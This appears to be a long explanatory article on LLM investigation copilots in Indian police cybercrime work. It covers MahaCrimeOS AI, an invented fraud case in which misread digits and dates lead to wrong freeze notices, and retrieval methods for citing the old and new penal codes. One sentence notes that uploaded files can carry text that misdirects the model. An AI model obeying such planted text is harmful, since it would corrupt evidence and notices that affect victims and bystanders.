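# Generative-AI copilots in police cybercrime investigation: retrieval, human review and over-reliance

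## What an investigation copilot is and why cybercrime units want one

An investigation copilot is a software assistant that drafts documents, looks up laws and procedures and suggests next steps for a police investigator, who remains responsible for the case. It is built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text by predicting what comes next. Police forces have started to give copilots to officers who investigate online fraud. MahaCrimeOS AI, for instance, has been in use in the Nagpur district of the Indian state of Maharashtra since April 2025. Online fraud leaves a long trail of bank transfers, phone numbers and internet addresses, and much of an investigator's work is asking other organisations for their records of it.

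### From complaint to charge

An Indian victim of online fraud can fill in a form on the government's National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal (NCRP) or call 1930, a helpline run by state police forces. According to Vikaspedia's *Citizen Financial Cyber Fraud Reporting and Management System*, the helpline operator records the caller's details and the fraudulent transactions, then submits them as a ticket on a separate system of the same name (CFCFRMS). The ticket goes to the banks, wallets and merchants concerned so that they can stop the money before the fraudster takes it out of the digital system.

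None of this opens a criminal investigation. In India, the police must register a first information report (FIR) to begin investigating a serious offence. The officer records what happened, when, and through which accounts and numbers, and names the offences.

Police also have to trace the money, which fraudsters pass quickly through mule accounts, bank accounts that exist to receive and move on stolen funds. *A race against time*, Lim's article on Microsoft's own news site, describes the case of a bank clerk in Nagpur who paid more than 3 million rupees (about $34,000) into a fake share-trading app. According to Assistant Police Inspector Ashish Singh Thakur, who handled the case, the funds had gone to more than 40 to 50 banks, and the police had to write to the banks and take statements from them.

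Each letter has to ask for the right things. A checklist for card fraud, Nagaland Police's *Investigation of ATM Card Fraud* (2019), tells the officer to request the account-opening form, the account statement, particulars of every transaction and a certificate under the law on bankers' records, which the court needs before it will accept the bank's copies. Other letters go beyond asking for records. Under section 106(1) of India's new code of criminal procedure, as Pradhi (2024) reports, an investigating officer can issue a notice that obliges a bank to freeze an account's digital transactions. ("Notice" here means any formal police request to a bank, telecom company or platform to supply, preserve, block or freeze something.)

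Phone and internet records come next. Under the Nagaland checklist, the officer asks the mobile company for the subscriber's details, the activation date, the customer's application form and the call detail records of both complainant and accused, with another certificate, this time for electronic evidence. The checklist cites the Evidence Act of 1872, which India has since replaced, so an officer who copied its wording today would cite a law no longer in force. Tracing an internet address to a customer takes two steps. A platform supplies the address from which somebody used an account, and an internet provider then looks up which customer had that address. Many providers assign the same address to one customer after another, so a request with the wrong time can return the wrong customer's name.

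At this point the officer has names, but not necessarily a suspect. The holder of a mule account may be an accomplice, a person who rented out the account for a fee, or somebody whose identity papers a fraudster used. The officer compares the records, looking for a phone number that appears on several account forms or a cash withdrawal that places a person at a machine. Any name or number found this way is a lead that still has to be verified. Once the evidence supports an accusation, the officer assembles the statements, replies and certificates into a file and submits a charge sheet to the court.

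### Why the work outruns the officers

Speed matters most just after the incident, and Rajeen N Mishra, a joint commissioner of police in Uttar Pradesh, told ETV Bharat that police should act within a "golden hour". Home ministry figures in Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Cyber Crime Cases Dip in 2024* put the fraud reported between 2021 and 2025 at more than 550 billion rupees. The authorities placed about 82 billion of that, roughly 15 per cent, under lien, meaning that a bank holds the money where it is. It is hard to say how much of the rest a faster police response would have caught, because a good deal depends on how soon the victim notices and calls, and a copilot that drafts a freeze notice in a minute is of little use if the victim reports the fraud a week later.

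The later stages are slower and more monotonous. Thakur told Lim that gathering the information for such a case used to take two to three months, that he could handle one case a month, and that a mistake or omission in a letter could mean starting again. Ram Ganesh, whose company CyberEye built the engine of MahaCrimeOS AI, said that the police had no standard notices for requesting information from banks and used different terms for the same type of fraud, which made related cases harder to link. Both men were speaking in a vendor's publicity, and Ganesh has a commercial interest in the product. Independent figures also show how often the same offence recurs. *Cybercrime Surges 18% In 2024 As Fraud, Impersonation Cases Rise* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that 16,657 of the 17,561 cybercrime cases Bengaluru recorded in 2024 involved cheating by personation with a computer.

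Repetitive work can still be difficult for someone who has never done it. DeepStrat's *Tackling India's Financial Cyber Crimes* (2022), which drew on interviews with investigators, lists a lack of training in cybercrime investigation among the problems, along with shifting internet addresses and failures in banks' identity checks. Harssh Poddar, the police superintendent who also heads the state company behind MahaCrimeOS AI, told Lim that some investigators "almost froze" when they got a cybercrime case and waited for instructions from senior colleagues. Training has since grown. Kashmir Life reports that more than 161,000 certificates have been issued through the government's online course for police and judicial officers, but that figure doesn't measure how much the course helps an officer with fifty bank statements to analyse.

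Some of the delay arises outside the police. *Cyber Crime* (Pajnoo, 2025) summarises the findings of a parliamentary committee, which observed that no Indian statute obliges foreign service providers to hand over data promptly, and that investigators depend on voluntary cooperation and slow treaty procedures. The committee also complained that cybercrime law is spread across several statutes. A copilot may well help an officer find the right provision, but it cannot compel a foreign company to hand over data.

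### What the caseload figures count

Two figures for India's cybercrime in 2024 appear in writing about copilots. Lim gives nearly 2.27 million "cases". *Microsoft unveils next-gen AI platform to boost cybercrime investigations in Maharashtra*, an IANS news agency report on the same product launch, gives over 3.6 million incidents and credits the NCRP. Both figures come from the home ministry's answers in parliament, but they count different things.

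Lokmat Times' *22.68 lakh cyber crimes registered, over Rs 22,845 crore lost by citizens* (2025) reports the smaller figure, 2.268 million, as the number of incidents of every kind on the portal (a lakh is 100,000 and a crore 10 million). IndiaSpend's *#DataViz* lists the portal's categories as crimes against women and children, financial fraud, and other cybercrime. The larger figure covers only financial fraud. The Week's *Citizens lost over Rs 22 845 crore to cyber criminals in 2024* (2025) puts it at 3,637,288 incidents, and Inc42's *Indians Lost INR 22,845 Cr To Cyber Fraud In 2024* breaks it down into 1.918 million complaints on the NCRP and 1.718 million through the CFCFRMS, the system that takes the helpline's tickets. The larger figure therefore includes fewer types of crime but combines two reporting channels, and IANS was wrong to credit it to the portal alone.

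The 3.64 million figure for 2024 probably also counts many frauds twice. Kashmir Life reports 6.589 million financial fraud complaints on the NCRP from 2021 to 2025. Subtracting 3.64 million for 2024 leaves fewer than 3 million for the other four years. But I4C, the home ministry's cybercrime coordination centre, counted about 3 million complaints of all kinds on the portal from 2021 to 2023, and The Free Press Journal's *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025* reports over 2.4 million more in 2025. Most portal complaints concern fraud, so fewer than 3 million is too low for those four years. Using 1.918 million for 2024 instead leaves about 4.67 million, which is consistent with the portal's totals.

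The loss figures support the same conclusion. Reported losses for 2023, 2024 and 2025 come to about 528 billion rupees, nearly all of the five-year total of 550 billion. The five-year total therefore seems to include the whole 2024 loss, although the five-year complaint count is too low to include the additional 1.7 million complaints. Most likely, many of the same frauds appear in both systems. This is an inference from the totals, not an official explanation, but it makes 2.27 million the safer figure for complaints.

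Neither number is a count of investigations. Police across India registered 101,928 cybercrime cases in 2024, and Rizwan reports that only 2.43 per cent of the complaints on the portal became FIRs. The registered cases equal 4.5 per cent of the 2.27 million complaints, a higher share presumably because people also report cybercrime directly at police stations. If every officer worked at Thakur's old rate of one case a month, the registered cases would occupy about 8,500 investigators for a year, and the complaints about 189,000. One officer's pace is a poor basis for a national estimate, but the gap between cases and complaints explains the appeal of a tool that promises to speed up both registration and the work that follows. However, if registering an FIR becomes easy, more complaints may turn into cases, and an officer will need to read what the tool has drafted for each one.

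### Six terms

An LLM works from a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language. An officer might give it a bank, an account number and a range of dates and ask for a letter requesting the records. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, a study of the risks of LLMs in the policing of England and Wales, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) describe how these models grew out of simpler ones that predicted the next or missing word, and can now handle many tasks without special training for each.

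A hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no support in the source material. Calder and colleagues give the example of a model that adds content to a witness statement, making a weak case look strong enough to charge. The same addition could make a strong case fail if the defence finds it and uses it to discredit the witness.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to the model before the model answers. An officer could ask about a search power and get an answer drawn from the official codes of practice, with references. An answer is "grounded" when the documents support its claims. RAG makes grounded answers more likely but does not guarantee them, because the search may miss the right passage or the model may misstate it.

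Human-in-the-loop means that a person must approve an output before it takes effect. A notice to freeze an account, for example, stays a draft until the investigating officer signs it. The officer decides whether to issue the notice, but the arrangement doesn't ensure that they read it carefully first.

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong and a proper check would have revealed the error. For example, an officer has over-relied on a draft freeze notice if they sign it with two digits of the account number transposed when the correct number is on the bank statement in the file.

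Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence or one's own judgement. An officer shows it if, for example, a copilot suggests the holder of a mule account as the main suspect and the officer still believes this after the bank reports that someone opened the account with stolen identity documents. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, but an officer who doesn't particularly trust software may also over-rely on it when short of time at the end of a shift.

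### Three kinds of tool

Discussions of "AI in policing" tend to run together products that have little in common beyond the model inside them.

A purpose-built investigation copilot takes in the complaint in a case and the records that arrive later, has access to statutes and the force's procedures, and produces case files, notices and suggested lines of inquiry.

A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot typically starts with what the officer types or pastes in. Smith, Shute and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Criminal Justice System*, a report for the research arm of the US Department of Justice, warn that many free chatbots collect what users enter and may be unsuitable for confidential material, while some private cloud services offer better protection. Just pasting a victim's bank statement into a chatbot can therefore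 breach confidentiality.

The remaining kind of copilot turns audio from an officer's body-worn camera or an interview into a transcript, and then into a narrative report. Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tried a similar tool for drafting witness statements, which Calder and colleagues single out as a rare police LLM tool with a published evaluation. The evaluators compared statements written by people with statements written by the tool, but the two sets came from different interviews, which may explain some of the difference between them.

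Independent evidence on purpose-built copilots is scarce, but some results from the other two apply to them. Calder and colleagues expect most police tools to rest on commercially available general models, and any product built on those models will share their weaknesses, such as their capacity to hallucinate. How often a weakness appears, and what harm it does, depends on the task. A reviewer can check a report drafted from a recording by playing the recording, but an officer checking a suggested suspect has to go back through bank, phone and internet records. A false sentence in a report misleads its readers, whereas a false account number in a notice can cut a stranger off from their money. Wrongly frozen accounts are a familiar enough grievance in India that the government opened a channel for complaints about frozen accounts and liens in April 2026, as IMPRI notes.

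Findings about time do not transfer well either. Smith and colleagues report that early research on AI-assisted report writing had not found the promised time savings. That result concerns an officer who would otherwise type one narrative, whereas a fraud investigator writes dozens of nearly identical letters and then waits for banks to reply. A copilot could save much more time on the letters than a report-writing tool saves on a narrative, although a template alone might save hours. Neither would make the banks reply sooner.

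The same caution applies within a single copilot. Drafting a letter from details already in the file, finding the statute that fits an offence and picking a suspect out of call records are separate tasks that can go wrong in different ways. A good score on drafting letters is not evidence that the copilot can identify suspects reliably.

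## How a complaint becomes a case file and a set of notices

MahaCrimeOS AI handles most of the steps between a victim's complaint and the notices sent to banks and phone companies. Its makers have published a fair amount about what it does but very little about how often it makes mistakes, so readers have to infer from the steps where errors arise.

### Who built it and who uses it

The Maharashtra government set up MARVEL, the state-owned company behind the tool, in March 2024, according to NITI Aayog's *‘MARVEL’ Brings AI-Powered Crime Prediction to Maharashtra’s Law Enforcement* (2025). MARVEL adapted CrimeOS AI, an existing CyberEye product, to the state's investigation protocols and configured it in Marathi, the state's main language, according to Microsoft's *Safeguarding Society with Visionary AI Leadership*. Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Rolls Out Microsoft-Powered MahaCrimeOS AI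 to All 1,100 Police Stations* reports that Microsoft supplied only cloud computing, access to models and engineering support. The police can therefore correct a badly worded protocol themselves, but if the underlying model is poor at reading handwriting, they have to wait for somebody else to improve it.

Sources differ on how many stations use the tool. Lim's article and Microsoft's press release *Maharashtra leads India’s AI-powered cybercrime fight* (2025) both give 23 stations in Nagpur. *Safeguarding Society* gives 25 in the Nagpur Rural police district. Its count includes the specialist cybercrime station, which may explain part of the difference.

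Accounts differ on whether the tool's expansion to all 1,100 police stations in Maharashtra is proposed, planned or under way. In Microsoft's release of 12 December 2025, Chief Minister Devendra Fadnavis "proposed" the expansion. Lim wrote that the tool "will be extended". Outlook Business describes the rollout as under way in its headline but as a future step in the article, and Business Today's *Maharashtra unveils India’s AI-powered fight against cybercrime, powered by Microsoft* (2025) describes a rollout in progress. All of these accounts go back to one announcement in Mumbai, so those that describe a rollout in progress are no better evidence than the one that describes a proposal.

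Reports from 2026 suggest that the state was still choosing which AI tools to adopt. The Indian Express' *Maharashtra’s Beed Police launch ‘deepeye’ pilot project using AI tools* reports that in May the office of the state's police chief shortlisted four AI projects for pilots of a few weeks before any statewide decision. One of the four came from Nagpur Rural, where MahaCrimeOS AI began, though the newspaper doesn't name the project. In June the Marathi newspaper Esakal reported that MARVEL was developing an "AI Investigation Platform" with an "Investigation Copilot" at its centre, which two police units would try before a decision on the rest of the state. Rediff's *How Technology Is Transforming Maharashtra Policing* (2026) reports that on 21 November Fadnavis announced that the government was developing Tapas Sarathi, a system to cover an investigation from FIR to charge sheet. He said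 that two pilot projects were in development and that the state would adopt the more effective one.

The June platform may well be a successor to MahaCrimeOS AI, since MARVEL is behind both and both centre on an investigation copilot. But the change is probably not just in name. Esakal reports that the new platform will run on police-controlled infrastructure inside the state, cut off from the outside internet, whereas MahaCrimeOS AI runs on Microsoft's cloud and uses open-source intelligence (information publicly available online). Tapas Sarathi could be the same programme or a competitor. The news agency report in Hindustan Times' *CM Fadnavis bats for tech use by police* mentions neither MARVEL nor MahaCrimeOS AI.

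On a cautious reading, MahaCrimeOS AI is confirmed in 23 to 25 stations, about 2 per cent of the state's total. None of the 2026 reports describes its use outside Nagpur. It may also have few users. *AI joins the Force For smarter probe, Maha Police deploy ‘Crime-OS’* (Fartode, 2025) reported from the tool's first weeks that one sub-inspector and one head constable at each station had learned to operate it, which would make about 50 people.

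### From upload to notice

An officer first uploads whatever the victim has brought. The bank clerk in Lim's article supplied the web address of the fake trading site, a social media account, mobile numbers, screenshots of messages and her bank statements. The tool accepts PDF files and handwritten notes in English, Hindi and Marathi, and Microsoft says it also accepts images and audio recordings. Submitted files can contain text that misdirects the model.

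All of this first has to become text. A PDF generated by a bank's computer usually contains the characters already, and a program can copy them exactly. Scans, photographs and screenshots contain only pixels, so optical character recognition (OCR) software finds the lines of writing, divides them into words or characters and identifies the letter or digit each shape most resembles. Alternatively, a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, can generate the text directly from the picture. Microsoft says MahaCrimeOS AI has "multimodal intelligence" but doesn't specify how it reads each kind of document.

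Older OCR often makes obvious errors, such as putting a letter in the middle of an account number. A language model's errors tend to be well formed, so a wrong account number looks normal and gives the officer no reason to check it again. Handwriting in Hindi or Marathi adds another difficulty because both languages use the Devanagari script, which has its own numerals. The Devanagari 4 (४) looks a lot like a Western 8, and the 1 (१) looks like a 9.

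Next, the tool sorts the text into the sections of a case file. Developers commonly build this step by giving the model a list of fields (the complainant's name, the date and amount of each payment, and the sending and receiving accounts) and asking for a value for each. The model can copy a number accurately but put it in the wrong field. For example, a bank statement shows the victim's own account number prominently at the top, and if the model enters that number as the receiving account, the case file will identify the victim as the suspect.

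The published accounts differ on whether officers use the tool before or after the police register the case. In Lim's article the complaint goes into the tool and the FIR follows, after 15 minutes in the bank clerk's case. But Assistant Superintendent Deepak Agrawal told Fartode that the officer uploads an FIR and the tool picks out the details. Perhaps stations do both. The order matters because a mistake made before registration can end up in the FIR, and the defence will later compare it with everything the victim says. If officers use the tool only after registration, they at least have an FIR written without it.

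Once the fields are filled, the copilot proposes an investigation plan. It draws up a list of tasks from the facts of the case and the Maharashtra police's own protocols, which CyberEye and MARVEL built into the platform. In a financial fraud, these tasks include asking a bank to freeze an account, having a phone number blocked and requesting the removal of a social media account. When call records arrive, the officer can ask the copilot what to do with them or accept its offer to analyse them. Poddar told Lim that officers get a very individualised plan for every cybercrime, but this depends on the tool classifying the crime correctly. If it files an investment-app fraud as a stolen-card case, the officer gets a sensible plan for tracing card payments that doesn't mention the app.

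Drafting the notices is the most mechanical step. A notice to a bank is mostly fixed wording, with an account number, some dates and a legal provision filled in, so it does not strictly need an LLM. An ordinary template would copy the values from the file unchanged, including any errors. A model that writes each letter afresh might also change a number that was right in the file. Neither Lim nor Microsoft discloses which method MahaCrimeOS AI uses.

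Thakur told Lim that he no longer has to worry about omissions or mistakes in his letters. That confidence is reasonable for the standard contents, such as the request for the account-opening form, which software can include consistently. It is misplaced for the particulars of the case, because their accuracy depends on the extraction.

It is also unclear how police send a notice. Outlook Business reports that the designers intend to connect the platform to banks, telecom companies and public databases. A direct connection would save time, but it would also remove one point at which someone might read the notice. Microsoft writes that human oversight "remains central" but does not describe when an officer approves a notice.

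### What other forces have built

Andhra Pradesh has divided the same work among several programs. ETV Bharat's *AI Module To Help Andhra Cops With Accurate Chargesheet, Evidence-Based Policing* (2026) describes eight modules. One of them, the Investigation Co-Pilot, follows a case from complaint to charge sheet. It identifies the offences and checks whether the case diary, the officer's running record of the investigation, follows the standard method for that type of case. Another, Digital Evidence AI, prepares notices to phone companies, banks, payment gateways and online shops, then compiles the replies and links them to the case. The New Indian Express' *AP Police roll out AI-powered policing pilot across three districts* reports that many of the modules began as entries in a police hackathon, and that the winners had four months to turn their prototypes into working products.

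C-Mitra, a 24-person police cell in Hyderabad, uses AI only at the start of a case. After a victim reports a fraud to the helpline or the portal, staff contact the victim and collect the details. The victim then prints the complaint, signs it and posts it to the cybercrime police station, which registers the FIR on receipt. Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad’s C-Mitra Uses AI To Draft Legal Complaints For Cybercrime Victims* does not specify whether the AI writes each complaint or the police used it once to produce a standard form. The difference matters because a standard form that lawyers have checked carries almost no risk of invented facts.

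The police in Beed, another Maharashtra district, developed DeepEye AI themselves. Gajbhiye's *DeepEye AI*, citing a police press release, reports that the system drafts FIRs from speech, telephone calls, emails and scanned documents. It also drafts panchnamas, the records of a search or seizure that independent witnesses sign. Hindustan Times' *Beed police launch AI-powered ‘DeepEye’ pilot project* reports that the system replaces more than 30 paper registers.

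| Tool | Starts from | Produces | Reported reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation Co-Pilot, Andhra Pradesh | Complaint, case diary, charge sheet | Applicable offences and a check for gaps; notices come from Digital Evidence AI | Pilot in three districts from February 2026, with statewide use planned within six months | ETV Bharat |
| C-Mitra, Hyderabad | Details the staff collect from the victim | A complaint for the victim to sign | One city; 1,000 complaints and 100 FIRs | Deccan Chronicle |
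| DeepEye AI, Beed | Speech, calls, emails, scans | Draft FIR, case diary, panchnamas, charge sheet | Pilot at one station; state evaluation in July 2026 | Gajbhiye |

Of these tools, DeepEye has come closest to an outside test. A panel made up of a company chief executive, a joint director of the government computing centre C-DAC and a professor from a science institute in Pune spent a day at the station and went through 65 test cases. The panel expressed satisfaction, but that does not measure the tool's accuracy. Even if the 65 cases were a random sample and DeepEye made no mistakes, its true error rate could still be as high as 4.5 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, because a tool with that error rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 65 right (0.955^65 ≈ 0.05). That rate would mean about one faulty FIR in every 22, which would not be rare at a busy station.

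C-Mitra gives victims a chance to read the complaint before the police act on it, and nobody is better placed to notice that the story is wrong. This advantage does not depend on AI. The step does add delay, since the signed copy travels by post or courier. Victims who never send it back may explain part of the gap between 1,000 complaints and 100 FIRs.

Gujarat has a related tool for drug cases. Officers upload an FIR and ask it questions about procedure. Its designer, Superintendent Abhay Soni, told The Indian Express (*How Gujarat Police’s new AI tool aims to make drug-related cases stronger*) that a lapse in a single procedural step can prevent a conviction, however strong the evidence is. He was talking about narcotics law, but his remark shows why police forces want software that checks case files for gaps as well as software that writes them.

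Outside India, the nearest equivalent among the tools with published descriptions is Longeye, an American program that searches and summarises the evidence in a case. *The Indiana Lawyer's Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* (2026) reports that 35 agencies have used it and that it draws only on the files investigators uploaded for that case. This should keep facts from one case out of another, but it does not prevent the program from misreading a page. Most of the cases have yet to reach a verdict. In England, the College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools*, due for completion in April 2026, set out to document what such tools are for, how they work and what outcomes their users intend. A force deciding whether to buy a copilot also needs to know how often its drafts are wrong.

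### One wrong digit and one wrong date

The following case is invented. Meera Joshi, a pharmacist in a town near Nagpur, joins a chat group about share trading in June 2024, and a man who calls himself Rohan persuades her to install an investment app. On 28 June she transfers 200,000 rupees to an account at Bank A whose number ends in 502746. On 30 June she receives 10,000 rupees of "profit" from an account at Bank C, which reassures her. On 3 July she transfers another 350,000 rupees to an account at Bank B. When she tries to withdraw her balance on 9 July, Rohan demands a commission first, and she realises that the app is a fraud. She calls 1930 that evening. The next morning she goes to the police station with a handwritten note in Marathi, a scanned bank statement and screenshots of the chat. In this example, the station has a copilot like MahaCrimeOS AI, although the real tool only arrived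 in 2025.

The tool makes two errors during extraction. Meera's statement gives a reference number for each transfer but not the recipient's account number, so she has copied the account numbers from the chat into her note, in Devanagari numerals. The tool misreads a 4 as an 8 and records the Bank A account number as ending in 502786. It also reads the date of the second transfer, 03/07/2024 on the statement, in the American order as 7 March. It reads the first date, 28/06/2024, correctly because there is no 28th month.

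Both mistakes look like facts in the case file. The file lists payments by date, so the fraud now seems to begin in March, three months before Meera heard of the app. Anyone who knows her story ought to notice, and a developer could program the tool to flag any payment that predates the first contact. The wrong account number is more dangerous because nothing about 502786 looks wrong.

The copilot then drafts a notice asking Bank A to freeze the account ending in 502786. If no such account exists, the bank replies that it cannot comply, and the police lose a day or more while somebody empties the real one. If the account does exist and the notice gives only its number, the clerk may freeze an uninvolved customer's savings while the 200,000 rupees remain available to whoever controls the account ending in 502746. If the notice also includes the transfer's reference number and the recipient's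 name, the clerk can see that they belong to a different account and call the police.

Bank B receives a notice for the March statement and sends it, but it shows no payment from Meera. If the fraudsters opened the account only in May, the bank instead replies that it has no transactions for the period. Either reply would be accurate, but could persuade an officer that the money cannot be traced further.

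The replies then go into the case file. A genuine letter from Bank A now gives the teacher's name, address and phone number under the account number that the file lists as the fraudster's. A copilot that then looks for suspects will find him. An officer who checks the notice against the case file will find that they match, because the notice was drawn from the file, and only Meera's handwritten note shows the mistake.

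Officers who type letters by hand also get digits wrong, probably quite often, but a typing error usually affects only one letter. When all the letters draw on the same field in the case file, one misreading gets into every letter that mentions the account.

The risk of a wrong notice also grows with the number of accounts. The Nagpur bank clerk's money passed through more than 40 banks. Suppose an officer uploads scans containing 40 account numbers of 12 digits each, and the software reads each digit correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance that it reads all 480 digits correctly is 0.999 to the power of 480, or about 62 per cent. In nearly four cases out of ten, at least one notice would name the wrong account, yet a vendor could truthfully advertise the tool as 99.9 per cent accurate. This is only an illustration, since real errors cluster on the worst scans and a digital statement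 should produce hardly any.

### Omissions, additions and translations

The wrong digit and the wrong date are extraction errors, meaning the tool misread information that was on the page. Such errors are easy to settle once someone suspects them, because the tool's output can be checked against the original.

An officer who checks every line of the draft against its source can still miss something the copilot left out. If the case file has fields for the payments a victim made but none for money she received, it will omit the 10,000 rupees of "profit" paid to Meera, and the copilot won't draft a notice to Bank C. Yet the Bank C account may be the most useful one in the case, because the fraudsters could have used it to pay small sums to other victims. The file will also overstate Meera's net loss as 550,000 rupees instead of 540,000, which a defence lawyer may point out.

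A draft can also add details that the complainant never gave. Suppose the draft complaint states that Meera gave Rohan a one-time password, when in fact she made both transfers herself. Victims of other frauds often hand over passwords, so an LLM trained on many such complaints may well add that detail. Gajbhiye reports that the Beed police trained DeepEye on more than 800 charge sheets and every FIR that the district had registered since 2017. That should help it write in the form the police expect. It could also make it more likely to write what complainants generally say, although nobody appears to have measured this. The false detail about the password would point the police towards a different kind of fraud and might count against Meera if she asks her own bank for compensation.

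Unfamiliar material in a draft may still be accurate. The COPS Office, the part of the US Department of Justice that supports community policing, has looked at tools that write reports from body-worn camera recordings. Users told it that the drafts capture speech the officer did not notice or does not remember hearing. An officer who deletes everything unfamiliar will therefore delete some true statements along with the false ones. Meera's complaint has no recording, so the officer can best check the draft by asking her when the tool produces it, while she is still sitting across the desk. She may be hard to reach a month later.

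Translation can change the meaning even when the tool has read every character correctly. The Hindi word *kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", and the listener normally tells them apart by the verb. On 2 July Rohan sent Meera a Hindi message with no verb, only "3.5 lakh" and *kal*, meaning that she should pay 350,000 rupees the next day. If *kal* is translated as "yesterday", the message appears to confirm a payment made on 1 July. Names can also change in translation. A surname with one spelling in Devanagari may appear in English as Chaudhari, Choudhary or Chowdhury, so a bank clerk has good reason to ignore a small difference in the name on a notice. This makes checking the name, which might have saved the retired teacher, less reliable.

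The Indian Supreme Court has met a related problem with SUVAS, its software for translating judgments. SUVAS handles some of the same languages and the same law as a copilot for Indian police would. Its translations were inaccurate where regional languages lacked an agreed legal vocabulary, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *India* (2026), and the Bar Council of India has been compiling a common one. Each translated judgment meanwhile carries a disclaimer relieving the court of responsibility for mistakes, but a disclaimer like this would hardly be workable on a police notice that freezes someone's account.

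A wrong date can also lead the police to apply the wrong law. India's new criminal codes took effect on 1 July 2024, between Meera's two transfers. The misread date, which falls in March, would put both transfers under the old codes.

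## How retrieval finds the law, and how citations still go wrong

Meera Joshi's complaint cannot become an FIR until somebody names the offences. A copilot could name them from its model's training alone, but most writing on Indian criminal law predates the codes that took effect in July 2024. With RAG, the copilot looks up the law before naming them. Microsoft says MahaCrimeOS AI has access to India's criminal laws through RAG, but publishes no figure for how often it finds or cites the right section. Calder and colleagues point out that a police force can add new documents to such a system without retraining the model, and that these documents take priority over what the model learned in training.

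### From the statute book to a cited answer

Developers first cut the documents into passages, since a whole criminal code is too broad to match against one question. Statutes are already divided into articles, paragraphs and items, and the research system for Korean police investigators described in *RAG based Question Answering of Korean Laws and Precedents* (Seo and Utsuro, 2025) stores each of these as a separate entry. Judgments have fewer natural divisions. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026), a test of retrieval on Canadian case law, cuts them at line breaks and full stops into chunks with maximum sizes from 1,024 to 8,192 characters and an overlap of 128 characters. The larger chunks generally did better, probably because they kept more context. A police protocol would be best split by step, provided each step keeps the name of the fraud it belongs to.

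Splitting a statute carelessly can change what a passage means. Indian criminal statutes follow many rules with lettered illustrations. In LawGist's copy of the new section on cheating, illustration (a) describes a man who falsely pretends to be in the Civil Service to get goods on credit. Software that mistakes "(a)" for the start of a clause will store this example as a rule. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), a benchmark of Bangladeshi law, avoids the problem by labelling each section's text, explanation and illustrations separately. It also records which sections the legislature has repealed.

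Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The officer's question becomes a vector *q* in the same way. The software compares it with the vector *d* of each passage, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ × ‖*d*‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions count. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles. As an example with three numbers instead of a thousand, suppose a question about an investment fraud is (3, 1, 0), the section on cheating is (2, 1, 0) and the section on theft is (1, 0, 2). The question scores 7/√50, or 0.99, against cheating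 and 3/√50, or 0.42, against theft.

Vector search is good at matching a victim's "he took my savings" to a statute that says "dishonestly induces". It is much worse at distinguishing provisions with nearly the same wording. India's old and new cheating sections are so similar that their vectors will almost coincide, although they apply to acts committed in different periods.

Keyword search compares the words themselves. The standard method, BM25, scores a passage on the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words and less to each further repetition. It will find section 66D if the officer types "66D", whereas vector search may well return 66C. Many systems run both searches and merge the lists. A common formula called reciprocal rank fusion gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) from each list and adds the two scores. A passage that comes second in both lists (0.0323) narrowly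 beats one that comes first in one and fourth in the other (0.0320).

Whether combining keyword and vector search helps depends on the documents. Zhao and colleagues found that the combination did worse than vector search alone, because BM25, the keyword method, performed so badly on their questions about judgments. On legislation, keyword search has sometimes done better than vector search. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested GPT-5 on questions about Luxembourg's civil code. With BM25, 8.3 per cent of its answers contained an unsupported claim, against 22.0 per cent with vector search. A police force would have to compare the methods on its own statutes and its officers' real questions.

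The system can then refine the list. A reranker reads the question together with each passage and scores the pair, which takes longer than comparing vectors but catches more. Zhao and colleagues fetched four times as many documents as they needed and kept the top quarter. Seo and Utsuro removed near-duplicates instead. Their method, maximal marginal relevance, picks passages one at a time by this score:

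λ × (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity to a passage already picked)

They set λ at 0.9. The penalty makes sense for judgments that repeat one another, but it could remove a provision needed in Meera's case. Suppose the old and new cheating sections each score 0.80 against the question and 0.98 against each other. Once the system has picked one, the other gets 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.622. A less relevant passage that scores 0.75 against the question and 0.40 against the picked section gets 0.635, so the system picks it instead.

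Finally, the software puts the question, the surviving passages and instructions into one prompt, and the model writes an answer with references. It generates the references the same way as the rest of the text, so unless other software checks them, it can attach the wrong reference to a statement or cite a section that was not among the passages.

### Two transfers under two codes

India's new penal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS), replaced the Indian Penal Code (IPC) of 1860. *The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023* (2023), its entry in India Code, the government's online statute collection, gives 1 July 2024 as the date it took effect. Despite the repeal, section 358, as reproduced in Devgan.in's *BNS Section 358*, preserves penalties for offences committed against the IPC and investigations into them. Meera's transfer of 28 June therefore falls under the IPC and her transfer of 3 July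 under the BNS, although she reported both on the same day.

| Possible offence | Transfer of 28 June 2024 | Transfer of 3 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that induces the victim to hand over property | IPC section 420, up to 7 years | BNS section 318(4), up to 7 years |
| Cheating by personation | IPC section 419, up to 3 years | BNS section 319(2), up to 5 years |
| Cheating by personation using a computer or communication device | Information Technology Act section 66D, up to 3 years | Information Technology Act section 66D, up to 3 years |

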